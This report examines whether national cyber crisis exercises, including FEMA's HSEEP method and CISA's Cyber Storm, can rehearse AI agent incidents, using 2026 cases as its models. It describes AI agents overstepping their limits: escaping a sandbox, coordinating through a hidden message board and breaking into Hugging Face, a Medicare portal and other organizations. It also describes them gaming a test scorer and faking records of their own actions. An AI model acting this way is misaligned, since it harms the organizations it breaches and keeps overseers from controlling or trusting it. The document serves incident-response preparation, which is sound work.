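# National Cyber Crisis Exercises as Templates for AI Agent Incidents

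## The basics of cyber crisis exercises and AI agent incidents

In a cyber crisis exercise, officials, managers and technicians rehearse their response to a simulated serious attack on computer systems, while organizers observe and record what goes wrong. Governments, companies and military alliances hold these exercises. In 2026, AI agents belonging to several developers broke into real systems without authorization, and it is unclear whether exercises designed around human hackers will prepare people for such incidents.

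The common US method for building exercises comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), or HSEEP, covers every kind of emergency, from chemical spills to disease outbreaks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the same method for its cyber exercises, the largest of which is Cyber Storm, a national exercise. The program is still active, and in June 2026 the US government's official journal published a request for public comment on HSEEP documentation, titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

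### Talking it through and acting it out

FEMA divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk about what they would do, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time, at least by making calls and mobilizing staff. It recommends a discussion-based exercise for reviewing a new plan and an operations-based exercise for finding out whether responders can carry the plan out.

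The simplest discussion-based exercise is the seminar, where speakers explain plans, legal authorities and procedures, much as in a lecture, and the audience says little. A workshop must produce something, such as a draft emergency plan or a mutual aid agreement. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a simulated event and gives the players a list of problems to discuss as a group. FEMA wants organizers to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". No equipment moves during a tabletop, according to CISA's *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021), and the facilitator decides who gets which message. A game adds rules and often a second team. Its organizers can script the consequences of each move beforehand or work them out during play.

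The simplest operations-based exercise is the drill, which tests a single function, such as restoring a server from a backup, usually inside one organization. In a functional exercise, managers and their staff carry out their actual procedures under realistic, real-time pressure, but the event and most movement of people and equipment are simulated. A full-scale exercise moves the people and equipment too, and often involves several agencies.

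Discussion-based and operations-based exercises give different kinds of evidence. A tabletop can reveal that two officials each believe the other must approve a shutdown, but it can't show whether the shutdown works. Operations-based exercises can test that, but they depend on existing plans. FEMA has evaluators compare what people did with established plans, and says that a drill needs clear procedures in place before it starts. An organization with no plan for a misbehaving AI agent would therefore gain little from a functional exercise yet, and would do better to start with a workshop or a tabletop.

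### One exercise from planning to report

Suppose a hospital group wants to run a functional exercise to rehearse a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock its files and demand payment. This example follows FEMA's steps.

Planning begins with a meeting to fix the scope and the objectives, which have to be specific and measurable. In FEMA's example, city staff are asked to put out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. The hospital might ask its technicians to isolate an infected network within 15 minutes of the first report. The planners choose a scenario only after setting the objectives, because the scenario exists to give players a chance to meet them. Further meetings fill in the detail, and nobody should make major changes after the final one. The planners normally do not play, since they know the story.

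Organizers write the story into a master scenario events list, a timeline of what they will do to the players and how they expect the players to respond. An inject is a piece of scenario information or a simulated event that organizers give to players at a set time. The control cell is the group of organizers who release injects, keep the exercise on course, and play everyone who is not taking part. FEMA divides this work between a master control cell, which coordinates, and a simulation cell, which plays the absent parties. The template in FEMA's *Exercise Plan* (2020) suggests roles such as reporters and next of kin. This report uses "control cell" for both groups.

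FEMA lists the fields that every entry in the events list should have. One entry for the hospital could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 14 |
| Scenario time | 10:20 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email |
| From | Laboratory manager (played by the control cell) |
| To | IT duty officer |
| Message | Test results will not open, and a note on the screen demands payment |
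| Expected response | Isolate the laboratory network; alert the crisis manager |
| Objective | Isolate an infected network within 15 minutes |
| Notes | Left blank for the actual time and action |

The email arrives at 10:20. The duty officer reads it, wonders whether it might be an ordinary fault, and phones the laboratory. Someone in the control cell answers as the laboratory manager and follows the script. If the officer orders the network isolated at 10:31, an evaluator writes down the time and the action, and the objective is met. If the officer has not given the order by 10:35, the control cell can release a contingency inject, a spare event that gives players another chance to do what the planners hoped for. For example, a second ward might report the same note. If the officer isolates the network earlier than scripted, the controllers record that and let play continue.

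Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, recorded how players respond to injects. They studied 76 students in 23 teams across five tabletop exercises of about 90 minutes each. Injects, such as news of a breach at the team's simulated organization, appeared in the team's web browser. The team agreed on a response and carried it out with simplified versions of professional tools, for example by blocking a suspicious internet address. It also answered emails from simulated colleagues and outsiders. Some tasks involved no writing, and some required a judgment, such as whether to inform the national cyber agency.

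Borchers and colleagues also tested whether a team did better when its emails showed the level of thinking that a task called for, from recalling a fact up to drafting something new. It did, but the effect was small. Each step of mismatch cut the odds of completing a task by about a third, but the levels and the mismatch together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in results. The researchers also scored a missing email as the largest possible mismatch, so some of the effect may come from teams that wrote nothing. The participants were students in a course or at a training event, so the result is weak evidence of how a minister or a chief executive would behave.

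When the hospital exercise ends, the players go straight into a "hotwash", a short discussion of what worked and what did not while memories are fresh. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. The evaluators then reconstruct the sequence of events, compare it with what the plans required, and look for the cause of each gap. For example, the officer may have been slow because the procedure did not specify who may cut off a laboratory. The evaluators' findings go into the after-action report, the written account of what the exercise showed and what should change. FEMA pairs it with an improvement plan that gives every correction an owner and a deadline, and wants someone to track the corrections until they are complete.

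### Attackers, defenders and referees

The hospital exercise represents the ransomware gang with a list of emails. Nobody plays the gang, so the attack can't shift to the pharmacy when technicians cut off the laboratory. FEMA's glossary has an entry for "symptomology card", which tells a volunteer which injuries to act out, but none for "red team".

The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is the better source for the terms red team, blue team and white team. The red team is a group of mock attackers. According to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, its purpose is to improve security by showing what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. The defenders are the blue team. According to NIST's *blue team* entry, they typically have to defend over a significant period and in realistic operating conditions. A neutral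 white team referees. Under NIST's definition, it enforces the rules, scores the teams and makes sure the contest does not disrupt the defenders' real work, so it is roughly the control cell of an exercise with live opponents.

In a live-fire exercise, the red team attacks working computers in real time. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs the best-known one, Locked Shields. The computers sit on a closed network, which allows the attackers to do real damage. This network is often a cyber range, which a glossary in the Cyber Policy Portal database describes as a virtual environment that can reproduce large networks running services and applications.

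### AI agent incidents and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. An AI agent incident is an event in which one or more AI agents act outside what their developer or user authorized and affect real systems or people. Both conditions must be met. An agent that tries a forbidden command inside a sealed test and fails has not caused an incident, because it affected no real systems or people. A break-in that an agent carries out on a criminal's instructions is not an AI agent incident either. It is a crime committed with a new tool, and existing cyber exercises already accommodate it.

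In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He notes that the field has not agreed on a definition and that other frameworks use the term more broadly. The narrow definition suits his focus on catastrophes. It also suits exercise planning, because a broad definition would cover both a test that got out of hand for an afternoon and a permanent disaster.

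An AI agent incident and loss of control can each happen without the other. If an agent breaks into another company's server and its developer switches it off an hour later, that is an AI agent incident without loss of control. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a society has relied on AI systems for so long that it can no longer collectively decide to turn them off. This could happen without any agent exceeding its instructions. An incident can also grow into loss of control, for example if an agent leaves dormant copies of itself on many devices before anyone stops it.

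Incident response mostly involves containment, the steps that stop an incident from spreading before anyone removes its cause. In a smaller agent incident, containment might mean revoking passwords or halting one company's software. For the worst cases of loss of control, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power grids and accepting terrible side effects. Exercises for the two kinds of incident would need different participants, and organizers who treat every agent incident as the start of a takeover are likely to have players practice decisions they will never have the authority to make.

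### Five features for comparing exercises

When comparing a cyber crisis exercise with an AI agent incident, five features matter most: whether the opponent reacts, how fast events move, who owns the affected systems and who has the expertise, whether the harm can be stopped or undone, and how clear the evidence is.

Much of emergency planning deals with hazards that do not react to responders, such as a chlorine leak, and a fixed exercise script represents these well. It is less suited to an intruder who watches the defenders and adapts. Gruetzemacher builds his framework on this difference. He argues that when systems merely interact badly, the trouble stops once someone breaks the connection between them, so automatic cut-offs are the right tool. An AI system that works against its operators calls for planned escalation. An agent incident could be of either type, and responders may not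 know which in the first hour.

The speed of an incident determines which decisions people can make. FEMA's model objective allows 15 minutes, and the student teams had 90. Gruetzemacher warns that some loss-of-control incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A tabletop exercise will hide this problem because the facilitator can stop the clock for discussion.

In the hospital exercise, one organization owns the computers and employs the people who understand them. An AI agent incident involves at least a developer, which controls the model and understands it best, and a victim, which owns the machines the agent entered. If the developer doesn't take part in the exercise, someone in the control cell has to improvise its answers, which may be the ones that matter most.

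How much players should be willing to sacrifice depends partly on whether anyone can stop or undo the harm. They can restore a locked file from a backup, but they can't undo the theft of data. Gruetzemacher adds that a remedy can fail later, because relaxing containment before the threat is gone may put everyone back where they started. An exercise that ends at containment doesn't test for this. Pandemic exercises have long had to deal with irreversible harm, and nuclear exercises with irreversible decisions.

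The last feature is the clarity of the evidence. Exercise planners write a "ground truth" document that sets out what has really happened in the scenario, and a member of the control staff keeps the details consistent with it. The players see only part of that truth, but a contingency inject can point them back to it when they miss a clue. Real responders get no such help and may have to work out whether they face a human intruder, a faulty program or an AI agent, and if it is an agent, whose it is. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves it outside his framework.

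Given these features, a format or finding carries over to AI agent incidents if it works for them unchanged. It carries over with a change if someone can specify the change, such as adding the AI developer as a player in an existing tabletop exercise. Otherwise it does not carry over. This report judges each part of an exercise separately, because a national exercise might have a reporting chain that works for AI agent incidents and a simulated attacker that does not.

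## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 unfolded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It is the best-documented AI agent incident so far, because both companies published timelines and outside researchers read what the agents wrote while they worked. OpenAI published its account in the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

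METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident. The only detailed account of what people inside OpenAI noticed and decided is OpenAI's own. All times below are in UTC.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability by having them attack practice targets in a sandbox, which should have no open path to the internet. Agents there fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI runs on its own network. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet against the rules. Others created a Hugging Face repository using login tokens that the site's users had left in public. At about this time, an OpenAI team saw message board activity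 and forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders correctly concluded that the scanning came from agents in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

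That advice probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. A hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, and the alert had a true and reassuring explanation.

The agents kept going, and late on July 4 their activity overloaded Artifactory and brought it down. Responders reacted more strongly this time. On July 5 they found an unauthorized user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt copy running early the next morning, reported the security flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The repair restored the service but did not stop the behavior that had broken it, and at 00:06 on July 8 an agent reached a public website again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped at the time that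 the message board existed or why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but people also received the June 27 alert in time, understood where it came from, and let the test run.

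### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had been given an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but by July 13 about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found a rough division of labor, in which one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active and others passed work further down.

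On July 10, agents found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The break-in began the next day, a Saturday, when a Hugging Face server returned internal configuration data to an agent at 04:38. At 16:07 agents ran their first command on a production machine. By 22:43, about 18 hours after the break-in began, they held administrator rights across several internal clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT company noze.

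The agents copied private source code early on July 13. The last action Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 that day, after its security team had cut network access. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests, and had not tampered with public models.

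According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. The company's AI-based alert screening eventually did. Hugging Face announced several fixes, including an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

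The attack was losing strength before Hugging Face cut it off. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, including every central coordinator METR could identify. METR doesn't know why. By noze's count, the agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. A responder who saw this decline could easily have credited an unrelated countermeasure.

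### A victim without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company could secure its own systems, but it didn't know who was behind the intrusion. It considered two possibilities for the model, a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. Both assume that someone intended to break in. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

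Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them read more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first rejected the material, because a request full of real attack commands looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers.

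On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about the disclosure and whether the attackers had touched its data.

Two days later, on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity on accounts tied to Artifactory. OpenAI's event log for that afternoon includes these entries:

- At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
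- At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine underneath Artifactory.
- At 17:34 an agent completed a hacking challenge from the test.
- At 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs.

Five and a half hours had passed since the alert. Some of that day's agents ran on a different model from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. They got administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

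OpenAI had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face until July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its own evidence. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI had the logs that explained why its server's name was in Hugging Face's evidence.

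On July 21, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source of the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. Between July 16 and OpenAI's announcement, the public could not rule out that it had come from one.

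OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to identify them. By July 23, its staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models involved. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, ten days after responders had started stopping test runs, it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. Other victims also learned late that they were affected. OpenAI did not confirm until July 28 that agents had entered four accounts on four outside services, and it said then that it would notify the owners.

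### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. After analyzing about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded instead that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. An ExploitGym agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. The agents worked out how to generate those flags within hours of opening the message board, so they already had the answers. But they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

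METR's explanation of the motive is better supported, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. However, OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR also found that the agents under investigation had faked records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, in small tests that seem to have targeted the scorer rather than human readers.

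Responders use an attacker's motive to predict its next move. A responder who believed that the agents wanted test answers would have locked up the test datasets and expected the attack to stop, while one who suspected criminals would have waited for a ransom note. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud, it used a mode that only simulates the result, which is odd behavior for a saboteur. But responders can't count on having an explanation in time. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months.

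### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine, not taking part in a hacking test. On June 18 it used a web portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. When the portal denied it access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

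The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of its models' behavior begun after the Hugging Face attack, and notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was disappointed by OpenAI's delay and promised that investigators would also look at why government systems had missed the breach. Some of the delay may have occurred in Canberra, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries there.

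The government also had to find out how far the problem reached. Albanese listed three more public bodies whose websites the agent might have used, and Marles then reported that those visits looked entirely normal. Responders in this position have to tell unauthorized visits from ordinary ones months later.

### Cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Claude models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library where programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

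Google's case looks similar. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life that is mainly about the Medicare breach, reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest case would predate it, and the earliest known case is likely to keep changing as developers search their old records. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

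Too little is public about these cases to tell what a responder saw, but they show that attacks like the Hugging Face one were not limited to one company.

### How long recognition took

The table shows the number of days since the first act in each incident. "Attribution" marks when someone established whose agents were responsible. Where only the month or an upper limit is known, the table gives a range or a maximum. It omits Meta's case, which has no date.

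| Incident | Date of act | Who detected it | Days to attribution | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, earliest case | April | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it | At most 120 | 91 to 120 |
| Google's cybersecurity test | May | Unclear | At most 146 | At most 146 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 84 | 84 to the government, 98 to the public |
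| Agents take over Artifactory at OpenAI | June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 1 | 61 to the full report |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | 9 | 5 by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| Agents break into OpenAI's cloud systems | July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Less than 1 | 38 to the full report |

OpenAI had described parts of its two internal incidents at the Black Hat security conference before the full report came out.

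The agents acted fast, and people were sometimes slow to recognize it. People inside OpenAI traced the activity to their own agents within about a day, both in June and on July 19, but in June they then judged it poorly. The long delays occurred when the machines belonged to someone other than the developer, because the victims could not easily tell whose agent had accessed their systems and the developer had no particular reason to look. The Hugging Face case went fastest because the victim itself noticed the intrusion and published within days.

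Agents took over parts of Hugging Face in 18 hours, but they had posted their first note 60 days earlier, and OpenAI's responders had traced the scanning to them two weeks earlier. In the Medicare case, the agent's speed made no difference because the government did not learn of its activity until September.

Six incidents make a small sample, and four involve the same developer, which also supplied most of the dates. The table leaves out any incident that nobody has found yet, so typical delays are probably longer than the ones it shows.

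### What an exercise would have to reproduce

An exercise based on the Hugging Face case should start two weeks before the break-in, with the alert of June 27. Planners could place it among several harmless alerts and attach the same true, reassuring explanation. Players who let the test run would then face the outage, make the repair and see the behavior return. If players miss a clue, controllers should not use FEMA's contingency inject, an extra clue that steers players back to the planned scenario, because it would spoil the exercise. Evaluators should record when the players first treat the problem as an agent incident.

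The evidence has to be split between two teams. One plays the victim and has 17,000 log entries that include the developer's server name. The other plays the developer and has recovered files that include the victim's stolen passwords. Neither team knows what the other has, and the organizers measure how long it takes for one to call the other. The control cell would be a poor substitute for the developer team. OpenAI spent days unaware of its own role and first called as a worried customer, and a controller who knows the answer would struggle to act that convincingly.

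Players should not know in advance that they are in an AI agent incident. If the exercise's title tells them, they start with part of the answer that Hugging Face had to work out between July 13 and July 20. Planners could give several groups the same opening injects but put a criminal gang behind the agents in only some of the groups. Always assuming an accident would then work as badly as always assuming an attack.

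June 27 and July 11 were Saturdays, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The weekend timing may be coincidence, but an exercise held on a Tuesday morning with every specialist present tests an easier case than a weekend incident.

After the players cut off the agents, the exercise script should continue with problems that occurred in July. Keys that earlier agents left behind still work, and one copy of the model is still running after staff have reported a complete shutdown. The investigators' AI tool refuses to read the attack logs, and some of the agents' own records are false. Organizers can include all of these problems without simulating a live attack.

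The Medicare case needs a different and much cheaper exercise. It begins when a foreign company calls to report that one of its agents entered a government website 84 days ago. The players have to find out whether they still have the logs, which other agencies the agent visited, and what they can tell the public before they have those answers. A one-afternoon tabletop exercise would be enough, and this is probably the more likely scenario for most governments.

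## Cyber Storm and the scripted national exercise

If the US government decided to rehearse an AI agent incident on a national scale, it would probably use Cyber Storm. The exercise has normally run every two years since 2006, and Congress authorized it as the National Cyber Exercise in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2021. The fullest account of how it works is CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report on the ninth exercise.

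A Cyber Storm exercise "never touches live systems", according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a reprint of CISA's announcement of the tenth exercise. The announcement also calls Cyber Storm full-scale, but CISA classified the ninth exercise as functional, a label that fits FEMA's definitions better.

### Sixteen months of planning

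Planning for the April 2024 exercise began on December 15, 2022, when about 100 people from government and industry met online to discuss the concept. ChatGPT was then two weeks old. Four more meetings followed, with 200 to 260 people at each:

- In March 2023, planners from the participating organizations worked out what each of them wanted from the exercise.
- In August 2023, CISA presented the core scenario and the group began to develop the attacker.
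- In December 2023, they finalized the core scenario and put the master scenario events list in order.
- In March 2024, they checked the timing, the effects of one sector's events on another, and the actions they expected from players. They also looked for gaps in each organization's part of the story.

A few dozen CISA officials could not write a believable attack on 200 different organizations by themselves. According to CISA, people who know those organizations help write it, and about a hundred planners then came to its headquarters for the exercise.

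CISA also held six preparatory events: three seminars for states and three tabletop exercises, including one for the food and agriculture sector. CISA counts 13 states as participating or observing, but its participant list marks three of them as observers and three as seminar participants, so seven played in the main exercise.

### Three days in April 2024

More than 2,200 people from over 200 organizations took part in Cyber Storm IX. Participants included 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies and 11 partner countries. The players stayed at their usual workplaces while the control cell ran the exercise from CISA headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. Lawyers, press officers, senior executives, shop-floor workers and customer care staff played alongside the technicians.

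The attackers were a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes, who set out to disrupt critical infrastructure such as food, power and water services. They used ADAMWare, a fictional rootkit (a hidden program that gives an intruder control of a system). It got into customers' cloud accounts through poor software development practices and poor control over who could log in and with what rights. Once inside, the attackers could move between systems, collect files and gain full administrator access. The planners based ADAMWare on flaws in the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers group leaked in 2016, and added exploits that no defender would have seen before.

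Some organizations had no applications open to the internet, so this route would not have worked on them. In their version of the scenario, the Snakes changed the code and delivered it through phishing emails or compromised websites that employees were likely to visit. The planners most likely fitted the attack to each organization before the exercise began, rather than having the attacker adapt during play.

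Food and agriculture was the main target, and 30 private organizations from the sector took part, including Kroger, Tyson Foods and Hershey. In the scenario, according to HSToday, food moved more slowly from factories to stores, grocery payment systems failed, and media reports of delays and errors confused the public. Players had to regain control of their systems, deal with exposed data and agree on what to tell customers.

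CISA's report explains how planners drew up the events list but does not reproduce any entries. An entry for a grocery chain might have had someone in the control cell call as a store manager whose card readers had stopped working. An angry post on the exercise's simulated social media could have followed an hour later. Organizers updated the simulated news and social media during play, and participants could add to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, issued a press release that existed only inside the exercise.

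Employees of real cloud companies sat in the simulation cell and answered customers' calls, so a player who phoned a provider reached someone who knew how it worked. Players called much less often than CISA had expected.

Government officials declared a "significant cyber incident" and graded its severity. An interagency group then recommended setting up a Unified Coordination Group to coordinate the federal response. The exercise ran out of time before players could see the coordination group fully at work.

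### How the scenarios changed

Two CISA web pages briefly describe the exercises. The older one, *Cyber Storm*, covers the first five in some detail, and *Cyber Storm IX* has a line on each of the earlier exercises up to 2022.

| Exercise | Date | Main feature | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | February 2006 | Attacks on information technology, communications, energy and air transport | Over 115 organizations |
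| II | March 2008 | A coordinated attack over several days that also hit chemicals, rail and pipelines | 5 countries, over 40 companies |
| III | September 2010 | A test of the new national response plan | 12 partner countries, 60 companies |
| IV | 2011 to 2014 | 15 smaller exercises instead of one large one | Over 1,250 participants |
| V | March 2016 | Health care and retail take part | Over 1,200 players |
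| VI | Spring 2018 | An incident affecting devices other than ordinary computers | Unclear |
| VII | August 2020 | Old weaknesses in the core infrastructure of the internet | About 2,000 participants |
| VIII | March 2022 | Industrial control systems and office networks together | Over 2,000 participants |
| IX | April 2024 | Misconfigured cloud services | Over 2,200 participants |

The scenarios have followed technology, from communications networks to connected devices and then to the cloud. CISA says that each exercise draws on real incidents, so an exercise about AI agents would be a normal next step. But CISA still usually describes a coordinated attack, in which someone intends the damage. In the Hugging Face case, no person seems to have intended the break-in. Players who have practiced only against deliberate attackers may spend the first days of a similar incident looking for one.

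Cyber Storm IV is a useful precedent because its organizers replaced the single large event with separate exercises over about three years. They ran these for individual states, groups of states and an international network of cyber agencies. The series is therefore more flexible than the three-day format suggests.

### Cyber Storm X

CISA scheduled Cyber Storm X for fall 2026 and announced that it would have 2,000 participants. In the announcement, CISA listed AI risks among the new challenges to infrastructure, along with geopolitical activity and compromised edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls where a network meets the internet. CISA did not describe the scenario. No account of the exercise seems to have been published by the end of November 2026, so it is unclear whether it took place and whether AI played any part.

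Even if the exercise included AI, it probably did not include the July incidents. The planners of Cyber Storm IX finished their events list four months before play. On that schedule, planners of an exercise in October or November 2026 would have finished their list in June or July, but OpenAI did not identify its agents as the source of the Hugging Face breach until July 21. Planners could have added an email or a news report after that, but a new core scenario would have meant reopening the work of more than 200 organizations.

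CISA also lost many of its staff in 2025, around when planning would have started, though it is unclear how this affected the exercise. Staffing had already limited the 2024 exercise, when some federal agencies could not spare people to help grade the incident and the FBI played a smaller part in receiving reports than it could have. Both gaps would do more harm in an AI agent exercise, because Hugging Face turned to law enforcement when it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

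MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that CISA is also preparing a new tabletop program on isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services. A utility could use it to discuss how to cut off an AI agent, though CISA did not design it for that. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) describes a new strategy that includes plans for modernized exercises and, under a separate heading, for securing new technologies that include superintelligence, but does not connect the two.

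### What a script makes possible

A script's main advantage is that it lets hundreds of organizations share one story. When a food producer phones a grocery chain on the second day, both have received events from the same timeline, so the conversation makes sense. Live attackers are hard to use on this scale. Cyber Shield 2026, a National Guard exercise about an attack on electrical power infrastructure, used opposing forces and required more than a year of planning and 300 supporting personnel. Cyber Storm took about as long to plan but included companies in 12 sectors.

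Playing from the workplace is another strength. In 2024, some organizations found that their main way of communicating was down and that they had no backup on record. They would have been less likely to notice this if everyone had been in one conference room.

The break-in at Hugging Face, an AI agent incident, involved two main companies and a handful of others, so most players in a 2,000-person exercise based on it would have had nothing to do. Cyber Storm better suits an event in which many organizations use agents built on the same model and the agents start misbehaving in many places at once.

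The 2024 scenario needs little rewriting to cover an AI agent incident. Suppose several grocery chains use an agent to order stock. After an update, the agent starts using passwords it finds in old files whenever a supplier's website blocks it. A supplier notices strange logins from a longstanding customer. The grocery chain notices only that its orders are going through faster than usual. The AI developer sees nothing odd in any single account. Players would have to compare notes across companies to recognize the problem, and a shared script works well for setting up that kind of puzzle.

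The list of participants would need to change for an AI agent incident. In 2024 it included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face, which was reasonable for an exercise about the cloud. CISA would have to recruit the AI developers, and it should make them players rather than put them in the simulation cell, as it did with the cloud companies. People in the cell mostly wait for calls, and in 2024 they got few.

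### When the players do well

CISA does not mention anyone playing the NS9 Snakes, and the events list was ready months in advance. The control cell could presumably delay or drop an event, but the Snakes could not change tactics in response to a good defense.

Suppose a food producer cancels stolen administrator passwords on the first morning, but the script has the attackers use them to copy customer files that afternoon. If controllers drop the event, the producer may have little left to do for two days. If they let the theft happen anyway, the producer learns that its quick response made no difference. Controllers can also invent another way for the attackers to get in, but then they have to improvise their moves and check that the new version fits what other companies have been told.

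The larger an exercise is, the more its planners have to limit how much any player can change. They can write a second version of events for one company that responds quickly, but not for 200 companies that also affect one another, because the shared story would soon become inconsistent. For an AI agent incident, planners could keep the script for most organizations and write alternative branches for a small group made up of the developer and its first few victims.

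Controllers can draw on decades of experience when they improvise a criminal gang, but they have very little to go on when they improvise AI agents. In July, a responder who had read the agents' message board might have tried posting a note saying that the check for cheating the agents feared apparently did not exist. No controller could say whether the agents would have believed the note and stopped, so a player who tried this in an exercise would learn only the controller's guess.

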